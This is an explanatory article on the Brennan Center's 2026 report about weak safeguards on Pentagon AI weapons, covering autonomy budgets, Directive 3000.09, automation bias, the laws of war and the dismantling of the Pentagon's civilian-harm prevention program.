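# The Brennan Center's 2026 warning about weak safeguards on Pentagon AI weapons

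## What the report says and the terms needed to follow it

The US Department of Defense has been buying artificial intelligence for use in war since at least 2017, when it began Project Maven, a pilot program to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Software that grew out of the pilot now helps military staff choose targets for air strikes. The department is also paying for drones that can find and hit targets with little human help or none. (Since September 2025 it has had a second title, the Department of War. Most people call it the Pentagon.)

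On 11 March 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice published *The Business of Military AI* by Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub, both senior counsel in its Liberty and National Security Program. They warn that the Pentagon is buying AI for war faster than ever while cutting the offices that test weapons and limit harm to civilians. The Brennan Center is a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. It also campaigns in Congress and in the courts, and calls itself part think tank and part advocacy group. The report has about 370 endnotes, but it argues for one side.

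### The argument

Toh and Ayoub first report that Pentagon spending on AI is rising and that much of it goes to a few technology companies. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026 alone. Toh and Ayoub single out Palantir and Anduril. Palantir sells data software, including the Maven Smart System, which gathers military data on one screen and helps staff find and choose targets. Anduril makes drones, surveillance towers and the software that runs them. Between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defense revenue grew by 54 percent in a typical year and Anduril's by 143 percent, faster than any other large contractor's.

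Those growth rates start from a low base. In 2025 each company took in a little over $900 million from defense, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, and Toh and Ayoub acknowledge that the established contractors still dominate. They worry about where the new money goes and who shapes the rules for it.

The report's evidence on influence is mostly about access. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees its acquisition strategy, though he has promised to stay out of most matters that affect Anduril. The Army made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on AI. Palantir roughly doubled its lobbying spending between 2020 and 2025, to $4.4 million, still well under half of what Lockheed spends. Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists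 (2026) that leading AI companies have gained influence by "framing too much regulation as a national security liability."

This is the weakest step in the argument. Toh and Ayoub show that executives and officials move in the same circles and hold the same opinions, but they do not identify a safeguard that the Pentagon dropped because a company asked. The current leadership might well have wanted the same changes anyway.

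The report's claims about the rules are better supported. Congress has passed few laws on military AI. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, lets officials waive its main check for "urgent military need" without defining the phrase. The Pentagon increasingly buys AI through contracts that are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The office that oversees weapons testing and the offices that work to prevent civilian harm have been cut deeply.

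Toh and Ayoub conclude that unproven systems may reach the battlefield and hurt people there, including soldiers. Software may misidentify civilians as fighters, and tired or hurried staff may accept the error. They also fear that turning people into data points on a screen makes killing feel routine, and that military secrecy and trade secrecy together will keep the public from hearing about failures. They chiefly recommend more testing, more disclosure and narrower waivers, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that leave too little room for human judgment. They do not ask the military to give up AI.

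### What the evidence can bear

Toh and Ayoub worked from public records, federal procurement data and interviews with AI and defense experts. The contract tables are the most reliable part because they give award numbers, dates and amounts that anyone can check. But Toh and Ayoub acknowledge that their account is incomplete, since Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending.

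The report says that AI-related program costs "could surpass $75 billion." The five large items it lists add up to about that much: $22 billion for soldiers' augmented-reality headsets, $10 billion for Palantir software, $9 billion for autonomous aircraft, $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $9 billion for cloud computing. Most of these figures are contract ceilings or forecasts, and much of a missile shield is hardware. The Army had committed $71 million under the $10 billion Palantir agreement, according to the report's appendix. A day after the report came out, the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) described the $75 billion as money the Pentagon "has allocated" since 2016, a claim the report does not support.

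Several claims about how well the technology works come from the press. The best known is Bloomberg's 2024 report that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. The account of American drones failing in Ukraine comes from a 2024 Wall Street Journal story. Both stories are old by the standards of AI, and the current software may or may not be much better. The Pentagon has published nothing newer that would settle the question, which lends some support to Toh and Ayoub's complaint about secrecy.

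The report also came out before two relevant official reviews, so Toh and Ayoub could not draw on them. The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, issued one in May 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the other on 14 October. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO review.

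### Who picks the target

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. For example, someone might send a drone to circle over a stretch of desert and destroy any radar of a certain type. The drone finds one and dives, and no person has looked at that particular radar first. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. With one setting changed, the same model of drone could send back a picture of the radar and wait for someone to confirm the target, which would make it semi-autonomous.

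A targeting support system finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to act on, but does not fire weapons itself. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which might show a planner forty suspected launch sites in order of priority, with coordinates. As Toh and Ayoub read the rules, software like this falls outside the directive until someone uses it to carry out a strike as well as suggest one.

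"Human in the loop" means that a person has to act before the weapon fires, for instance by looking at the target and pressing a button to approve it. The Pentagon does not require this, although many people assume it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which the Congressional Research Service takes to mean broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who chose to launch the radar-hunting drone over empty desert rather than a city might already have exercised enough judgment.

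Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to a machine's output over their own judgment or other evidence, and it occurs even with a person in the loop. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) give the example of the Patriot air defense system in Iraq in 2003. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, even though the system did one narrow job and had been tested for decades. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later concluded that the crews could not challenge the system's readings once the assumptions behind it failed.

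### The laws of war

Three rules govern any attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The fullest written version of these rules is a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified. The United States still accepts the core of the rules as binding.

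Lawyers judge a commander by what he or she could reasonably have known at the time. So a strike that kills fifty people because of a bad database may be lawful if the commander took proper care and had good reason to trust the data. This limits how well the law protects people from faulty software. If a program misreads an image or undercounts the people in a building, the legal decision rests on false information, and everyone involved can follow the rules and still kill the wrong people. Protection therefore depends heavily on checks made before anyone considers a strike.

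### Where the safeguards act

Suppose a targeting support system flags six trucks behind a market as rocket launchers, but they are actually carrying drilling pipe. A nearby drone could hit them.

The Pentagon's earliest chance to prevent this strike came years before, when it bought the software. A contract can give the government the right to see how the company trained its product and to run independent tests on it. Without those rights, the military might never learn that nearly all the training pictures showed open desert in daylight.

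In operational testing, ordinary troops try a system in conditions as close to combat as possible. Here, those conditions would include rain, dusk and many trucks that are not launchers. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or testing office, oversees these trials for major weapons. A good trial would measure how often the system is wrong, for example one false launcher in every eight it identifies, so that commanders could plan for the errors.

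If the drone is autonomous, it also needs approval. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review, meaning that top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. If the drone waits for an operator to pick out the trucks, it is semi-autonomous and would normally not need this review.

On the day of a strike, the people in the operations room are responsible for checking the target. Military doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry summarize it, calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves the strike. An analyst who has twenty seconds instead of twenty minutes will probably trust the screen and not pull up last week's imagery, which might show the same trucks parked at a well.

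If the missile lands anyway, an investigation can still prevent a similar strike. Investigators would want to know what the software displayed, what confidence level it gave its rating and who accepted that rating. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm does not address AI's role in a decision. An inquiry could therefore blame the analyst without correcting the software, which would continue to flag pipe trucks across the country.

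Any one of these checks can fail without causing harm if another works. Toh and Ayoub are alarmed because they found that the Pentagon has loosened several at once.

### The case for speed

Neither the Pentagon nor the companies named in the report appear to have responded to it publicly, and no defense scholar seems to have published a rebuttal. Press coverage such as Wilkins's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* included no reply from the Pentagon or the companies. There is still a serious case against Toh and Ayoub, but it has to be drawn from what officials and executives were saying independently of the report.

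In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), which Toh and Ayoub quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum sets up seven "pace-setting projects," each with one accountable leader and monthly progress reports. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the memorandum lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where obstacles must be removed. Contracts for AI services must begin to allow "any lawful use."

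Critics most often quote the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is a term from AI research for how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk. He explains his reasoning more clearly in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, from the 12 January speech that introduced the strategy. He argued that rivals are already racing, so a weapon that arrives a decade late protects nobody, and that an organization never learns if it never lets anything fail. On this view, delay also kills people, but less visibly. The speech defines "responsible AI" as truthful, secure and within the laws that govern the Pentagon, so Hegseth did not propose setting the law aside.

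Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, makes the broader claim that the United States has "lost deterrence," meaning that its enemies no longer fear it enough to hold back. In an essay attached to *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025), Sankar argues that the capacity to keep producing weapons deters enemies, and that America has lost that capacity because of the way the Pentagon buys. By this account, a major new weapon takes a decade or two to arrive at scale, and the stocks on hand would last days in a hot war. Sankar also says that the Pentagon is the only customer and that its rules have driven off companies that have other customers. By Sankar's figures, specialist defense firms' share of spending on major weapons has risen from 6 percent before the Berlin Wall fell to 86 percent now. Sankar made the case again in Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has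 'lost deterrence'* (2026), a week after the Brennan Center's report appeared.

Palantir stands to gain from Sankar's argument, but that does not make it false. The evidence for lost deterrence is a list of hostile acts since 2014, from Crimea to attacks on American bases, and it is hard to say how many of them a faster Pentagon would have prevented. More importantly, the argument is about how much the country can build and which companies are willing to bid. A reader could accept nearly all of it and still want someone to check that the targeting software can distinguish a launcher from a pipe truck.

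The most concrete support for the case for speed comes from Ukraine. Cheap drones have changed that war quickly, and the Wall Street Journal's *The Business of American Military Deterrence* sums up the cost problem as a $2 million interceptor shooting down a $2,000 drone. The war also supports autonomy, because a drone that can finish its mission alone is still useful when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. But the AI-powered drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine often fell short of their advertised range and succumbed to fairly basic jamming, which Toh and Ayoub take to show the need for realistic testing at home. An advocate of speed could answer that the front line was the realistic test, and that the companies discovered these problems sooner by going there.

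Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has given the examples of autonomous weapons that are hardest to object to. In remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he imagined having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to tell by eye what to shoot at. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones on its own over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Both weapons are defensive, and there are few civilians for them to hit by mistake. Michael also said that the degree of autonomy should depend on the risk. Toh and Ayoub are mostly worried about higher-risk uses, strikes on targets among civilians, where the same reasoning would call for more human control.

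Kane and Chaudhry disagree with Hegseth about which delays are worth keeping. They accept much of his complaint, even though Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, and they think many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal." Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, which makes little sense for models that change every few weeks. They would speed up that certification, but they would never relax the separate work of finding out whether a model does what its seller claims and how it fails. Hegseth's memorandum lists both among the barriers to remove.

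A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 partly addressed this concern by requiring that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the standard precise. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office to enforce the standard and directed no money to the work. They also report that the pace-setting projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, and that by mid-August the Pentagon had made no statement about their status.

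## The $13.4 billion request and what it counts

The $13.4 billion figure comes from a press briefing on 26 June 2025, when Pentagon officials presented their budget request for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). A reporter asked how much of the request was for AI and how that compared with the year before. A senior official gave this figure for "autonomy and autonomous systems," and a Navy official added that AI ran through many of the Navy's weapon systems. Neither gave a total for AI in the transcript, the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*.

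This was the first year the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section in the budget, so there is no earlier total to compare with the $13.4 billion. Only the Navy offered a comparison. Its $5.3 billion request for autonomy was $2.2 billion more than in 2025.

Most of the $13.4 billion was for aircraft. The official listed $9.4 billion for "unmanned and remotely operated aerial vehicles," $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software that lets these machines work together. The transcript has $7.34 million for underwater systems, which must be a slip. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives $734 million.

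These parts add up to about $13.24 billion, roughly $156 million short of the total, and the Pentagon does not seem to have explained the difference. Rounding could account for it, because the three largest parts and the total are rounded to the nearest $100 million. But nearly all the rounding would have to go in the same direction, so the official may also have left out a small category.

### Drones with little AI, and AI outside the drones

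The request covers much that few people would call an AI weapon. For example, a crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper and decides when it fires. In its *Program Acquisition Cost by Weapon System* (2025), the Department of Defense sought $340 million for Reapers in 2026 and $691 million for the Triton and related surveillance drones. It sought $1.14 billion for the MQ-25, a Navy drone that refuels other aircraft in flight, and $804 million for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighter pilots.

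The Pentagon did not identify which programs it counted in the $13.4 billion, but all four fit its description of the aerial category. If all four are included, the most expensive is a tanker, which can be highly autonomous but does not pick targets. The combat jets are much closer to what worries Toh and Ayoub, and they would account for less than a tenth of the money for aircraft.

The rest is hard to review item by item. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, counted the lines by searching budget documents for "autonomy," "autonomous" and "remotely operated." Sixty-two were for procurement. The total of 348 is an estimate, because such a search can include programs that mention autonomy only in passing and miss programs that use other words. Still, a member of Congress who wanted to know what the $13.4 billion would buy would have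 had to read several hundred documents.

The figure also leaves out much of the Pentagon's AI. Toh and Ayoub point out that it excludes AI built into other weapons and surveillance systems, as well as AI that forecasts repairs, finds bottlenecks in supply chains or does office work. It includes the refueling drone but appears to exclude the Maven Smart System, which helps choose targets for air strikes, since nothing on the official's list would cover it. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on Maven through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024. The autonomy figure also excludes $200 million, included in the same briefing, for automation and AI to speed up the Pentagon's financial audit.

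Toh and Ayoub's separate estimate of $75 billion covers more kinds of AI, but it combines amounts from different years. The contract for augmented-reality headsets dates from 2018 and the cloud computing contract from 2022, while the forecast for autonomous aircraft runs to 2029. Microsoft never produced an effective headset, and the Army has since reassigned that contract to Anduril, so its full $22 billion may never be spent. Toh and Ayoub describe only one of the five large items, the $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, as money Congress has appropriated.

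The two figures should not be added together, because the Collaborative Combat Aircraft is in the $75 billion and very probably in the $13.4 billion too. Dividing the $75 billion by a number of years also would not give an annual budget for military AI, and Toh and Ayoub make neither calculation.

### What Congress provided for 2026

The Pentagon split its 2026 request between two bills, seeking $848.3 billion through the regular annual budget and $113.3 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Officials liked reconciliation because the money would last ten years and come with fewer restrictions.

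The 2025 reconciliation law provided about $152 billion for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon reported allocating most of it to weapons programs in 2026. Congress also passed the ordinary defense appropriations act for 2026, which provided additional money.

Nobody appears to have published the total amount the two laws provided for autonomy. The reconciliation law makes that total especially hard to work out because Congress assigned sums to broad purposes or particular weapons and did not issue the usual report matching each sum to a budget line.

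Some programs depended almost entirely on reconciliation. *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that the request included $137.2 million for small and medium undersea drones through reconciliation and only $4.8 million through the ordinary budget. These drones had received $53 million the year before. Anyone who looked only at the ordinary budget would have concluded that the Navy was giving up on them.

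The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the new money almost a year after the reconciliation law passed. This qualifies Toh and Ayoub's warning about the pace of buying, because the Pentagon's contracts have not kept up with its very rapid growth in requests.

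### From Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The 2026 figure is clear for one small organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million. It took over from Replicator, a program the Biden administration started to acquire thousands of cheap, expendable drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, oversaw Replicator, while the new group belongs to Special Operations Command.

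Officials have said little about what the group has achieved since the Pentagon set it up in 2025. In January 2026, the group and the Defense Innovation Unit launched a $100 million contest for technology that could direct drone swarms on a commander's orders. Applied Intuition, a maker of autonomous software, led one of the successful teams. Toh and Ayoub report that this team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions the drones can follow.

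Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called the group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and tells them what needs fixing. He added that the military services would carry out many of the resulting programs, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. So even if the group had a large budget, a few officials at Special Operations Command would not be buying all the drones themselves.

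### The 2027 request

On 21 April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the group's 2026 funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office.

Some accounts give the figure as $53.6 billion, which leaves out the $1 billion that the Pentagon put in its ordinary budget, as Breaking Defense explained in *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The $53.6 billion, about 98 percent of the request, depended on Congress passing another reconciliation law.

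The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, on the water and under it |
| Defense against drones | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other protection, covering more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport |
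| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let drones work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Operators, exercises and upkeep |

The 2027 figure covers more than the $13.4 billion request for 2026, so comparing them does not show that spending on autonomous weapons was due to quadruple. In 2026 the Pentagon counted defense against drones separately, at $3.1 billion, and the official's list had no category for logistics. Without those two items, the 2027 figure falls to about $25.7 billion.

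The 2027 figure leaves out large drones that the 2026 figure probably included. The Congressional Research Service lists the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the MQ-25, the Reaper and the Triton separately, at about $5.7 billion in total. Adding them brings the 2027 total to about $31 billion, somewhat more than double the 2026 figure. Even this rough comparison may overstate the increase, because the Pentagon calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment" and did not say how much it would spend in the first year.

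Hurst also announced $21 billion for munitions, drone defenses and advanced systems such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Adding the $53.6 billion brings the total to roughly $75 billion, which is unrelated to the Brennan Center's $75 billion. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal described the request as a tripling. That implies a starting point of about $25 billion, but the Pentagon's own 2026 figures for autonomous systems and drone defenses add up to only $16.5 billion. The Journal may have counted more programs.

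As in 2026, much of the money for AI was elsewhere. The Pentagon wanted another $46 billion for AI infrastructure, mainly computing centers and the chips for them. It sought $500 million more for the pace-setting projects in Hegseth's AI strategy and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence," whose details are classified. All of this was also in the reconciliation request.

Hurst asked for the money through reconciliation because that would give the Pentagon more choice about when to commit it, which is useful when the technology changes fast, and because much of the increase was, in Hurst's view, a one-time boost. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, said that drones now change in weeks, so the Pentagon did not want to settle on one design and buy it forever.

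But the arrangement also makes oversight harder. The public explanation of the $53.6 billion is about a page long and refers readers to classified material for more. If Congress had passed the money in the same form as the 2025 law, it would have been difficult to trace the money from the statute to a particular drone. This request came out after Toh and Ayoub published their report, but it illustrates their complaint about secrecy better than the $13.4 billion does.

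### How much Congress has granted

Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June, Senate appropriators were already playing down the chances of a second defense reconciliation bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that if the bill failed, the fallback of the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was for the Pentagon to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones.

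Over the summer, three of the four congressional defense committees finished their bills, and each supported only the $1 billion from the ordinary budget. In *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, McDougal (2026) noted that none of the three had addressed the $350 billion in total the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation. The Senate's version of the yearly defense policy bill would hold back some of the group's money until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

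On 14 October, two weeks into the new fiscal year, Secretary Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

The fourth committee, Senate Appropriations, was more generous. In November it proposed an additional $3 billion for the group and $2 billion more for a task force that defends against drones. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, puts the bill's total for drones and drone defenses at $6.2 billion. If the $3 billion comes on top of the original $1 billion, the group would get $4 billion, which is about 7 percent of what the Pentagon requested but nearly 18 times the group's 2026 funding.

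The committee wanted this money in the ordinary budget because, it argued, companies invest in factories when they can expect steady yearly funding, which one-time infusions don't provide. Like Sankar and other advocates of faster buying, the committee wanted more production, so its objection was not an argument for slowing down.

The larger sum now looks out of reach. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen." Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) also reports that Rogers said any smaller bill would have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Drones would then have to compete with those operations for money.

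As of 19 November 2026, Congress had enacted neither the reconciliation money nor a full-year defense budget for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft bill that month. McDougal had reported in August that both chambers were planning stopgap funding, which normally keeps programs at about the previous year's level. That would give the group about $225.9 million a year. Toh and Ayoub are right that the Pentagon wants to spend far more on autonomy, but the $54.6 billion is still only a request. Even the smaller sums being considered in Congress would be a large increase.

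### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, while that request was stalled, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. A four-star officer would lead it. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Combatant commands plan and run operations in one region or one field, such as cyber warfare. They generally rely on the Army, Navy and other services for equipment.

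The new four-star command would have what Hegseth called "service-like authorities," which suggests that it would do some of its own buying. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that its stated purpose is to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with the technology. Xinhua reported that The Wall Street Journal expected the command to change how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones.

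Putting those three jobs in one place could save a lot of time. An officer who hears from troops that a drone keeps losing its signal could have the maker fix it without going through several other offices. The risk is that people under orders to field drones quickly would also judge whether the drones were ready. The Pentagon has already cut the independent office that might overrule them.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a four-star command for robot warfare into its version of the defense policy bill, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). Hegseth may therefore find it easier to get Congress to approve the command than the $50 billion.

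## The cuts to the offices that work to prevent civilian harm

The Pentagon's civilian harm program cost about $80 million a year before the cuts, according to officials quoted in ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). That is about 0.6 percent of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026. The money paid for specialists in the commands that run American military operations, and for a small center near the Pentagon that trained and supported them. The specialists told commanders where civilians were, questioned whether a target was what it seemed to be, and worked out after a strike who had been hurt and why, but they did not approve strikes.

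Little of this work involved AI, but it is relevant to Toh and Ayoub's warning because the people who did it were well placed to catch a mistake by targeting software before a strike, or to trace it afterwards.

### Before, during and after a strike

Civilian environment teams mapped population density, infrastructure and essential services so that commanders could foresee a strike's indirect effects, according to *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security article by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group that supports the program. Bombing a substation, for example, might also stop the pumps that supply a town's water. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) adds that the plan called for mapping in real time. Older maps are less useful when many residents have since fled.

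Red teams challenged the case for striking a target. For the six trucks behind the market, a red team would ask what else they might be and what evidence would settle the question. This directly counters automation bias, because someone is assigned to question what the screen shows. The 2022 plan called for red teams throughout the targeting process, including during a strike. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had already brought such analysts into its targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, an earlier series of strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen.

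After a strike, a civilian harm assessment cell took over. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The cell receives a report of harm from troops, the press, an aid group or anyone else, and establishes the date, the place and what may have happened.
2. It compares the report with records of American operations. If no operation fits, the unit can recommend going no further.
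3. If one does fit, people who had no direct part in the strike assess it, using military video and intelligence as well as outside evidence. They ask whether American forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians.
4. A commander can order a fuller investigation, for instance if someone may have broken the rules.

The assessment is also supposed to identify the cause, so that the military can avoid repeating the mistake. The military can reopen a case years later if new evidence emerges. Africa Command had acknowledged killing a woman and a child in a 2018 airstrike near El Burr, Somalia. After outside groups sent more information, its staff reexamined footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

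### The law behind the program

In 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of developing its policy on civilian casualties and overseeing compliance with it. The policy must include, among other things, a way for the public to report casualties and a process for learning from them. These requirements are in the defense policy law for fiscal year 2019, in a provision that is now a note to 10 U.S.C. 134.

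Congress enacted a second law, 10 U.S.C. 184, as part of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2023. It requires the defense secretary to operate the Civilian Protection Center and gives the Center nine purposes, including training, guidance and keeping a repository of information on civilian harm.

The Pentagon set out the details in two documents. Its action plan of August 2022 set 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The plan followed press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, and drew on nine official and RAND studies going back to 2013. In December 2023, the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, the policy that the 2018 law requires. Hunke, who manages the US program at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, points out that the Pentagon began developing the instruction under the first Trump administration.

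These documents are not equally binding. Hegseth could cancel the action plan at any time, and he could rewrite the instruction as long as the new version still covered what Congress listed. Only Congress can end his duty to operate the Center. However, the instruction relies on the action plan to supply the people and tools, so if the Pentagon drops the plan, it may be unable to follow its own policy.

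### What the inspector general found

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) began evaluating the action plan in October 2024, before Trump returned to office, and finished its report on 13 May 2026. Its staff asked each part of the Pentagon for evidence on all 133 actions. They judged that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. (An appendix gives these counts as six and five, without explaining the difference.) By July 2025 they had downgraded all 11 to "at risk." When the deadline passed in September, the Pentagon had not fully completed any of the objectives.

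The Pentagon had finished some of the 133 actions, although The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) calls all of them incomplete. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, had revised eight manuals of joint doctrine, including the one on targeting. Five of the ten commands examined had drafted their own policies. The Army had reopened a school for red teams.

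However, "mostly complete" was a generous label. It applied to an action if more than half of the responsible offices had finished or were expected to finish by the final deadline, even if they had missed an earlier one. Progress was also limited in the areas that would matter most in a war. Only three of the ten commands could show that they had even partly included the civilian environment in their operational plans, and only a few had practiced using their assessment cells.

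The lack of a standard level of confidence for identifying targets matters especially for targeting software. The action plan required the Joint Staff to standardize the terms that military staff use for how certain they are. The Joint Staff put standard terms into its manuals, but the inspector general objected that doctrine is only advice and that nobody had standardized how confident staff must be to identify a target positively. "High confidence" could therefore be enough for a strike in one command and not in another. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had required only common terms. That is a fair reading of the action, but it leaves the required level of confidence unstandardized.

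### Delays before the cuts

Some of the failure predates Hegseth. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the Pentagon (the inspector general gives both numbers) had trouble hiring qualified people. Civilian hiring was slow, and the military had no career track or job code for preventing civilian harm, so managers had no easy way to find suitable candidates.

A steering committee of senior officials was supposed to resolve such problems. It met seven times in two years. It settled which offices were responsible for which actions only in December 2024, with less than a year to go, and even then some entries just read "combatant commands." The committee tracked progress with a tool that relied on offices' own reports, and an official in the policy office admitted that the data was incomplete and inaccurate.

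Delays in one part of the Pentagon held up work in another. For example, commands had to assess how well allied forces protect civilians, but the policy office did not finish the standards for those assessments until October 2024. The GAO had also warned in March 2024 that some officials did not know what the plan was ultimately meant to achieve. It recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals, but the Pentagon declined.

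The Joint Staff disputes much of this, saying that the committee did assign responsibilities and that its own staff checked what the commands reported. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had provided no new evidence. The inspector general's staff could not check for themselves because the policy office refused to let them observe a committee meeting or use the tracking tool.

The program was probably going to miss its deadline, at least in part, even before later events put every objective in danger. In February 2025, the inspector general's staff thought ten actions were at risk of running late.

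### Dismantling without a decision

That same month, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army, which hosted the Center, separately proposed that Hegseth close the Center or shrink it drastically. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. Ismay and Khan report in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials told staff in March that the Center and the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm would close. On 29 May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal 10 U.S.C. 184. Its budget request in June cut the program's funding and eliminated positions across the commands and services.

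Congress did not repeal the law, and as of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal. The program still broke down, mostly because of uncertainty and a lack of money, so nobody had to issue an order that Congress or a court could challenge. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the incident database and red team instructors. An official at one command told the inspector general that the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend resources on something that might soon change.

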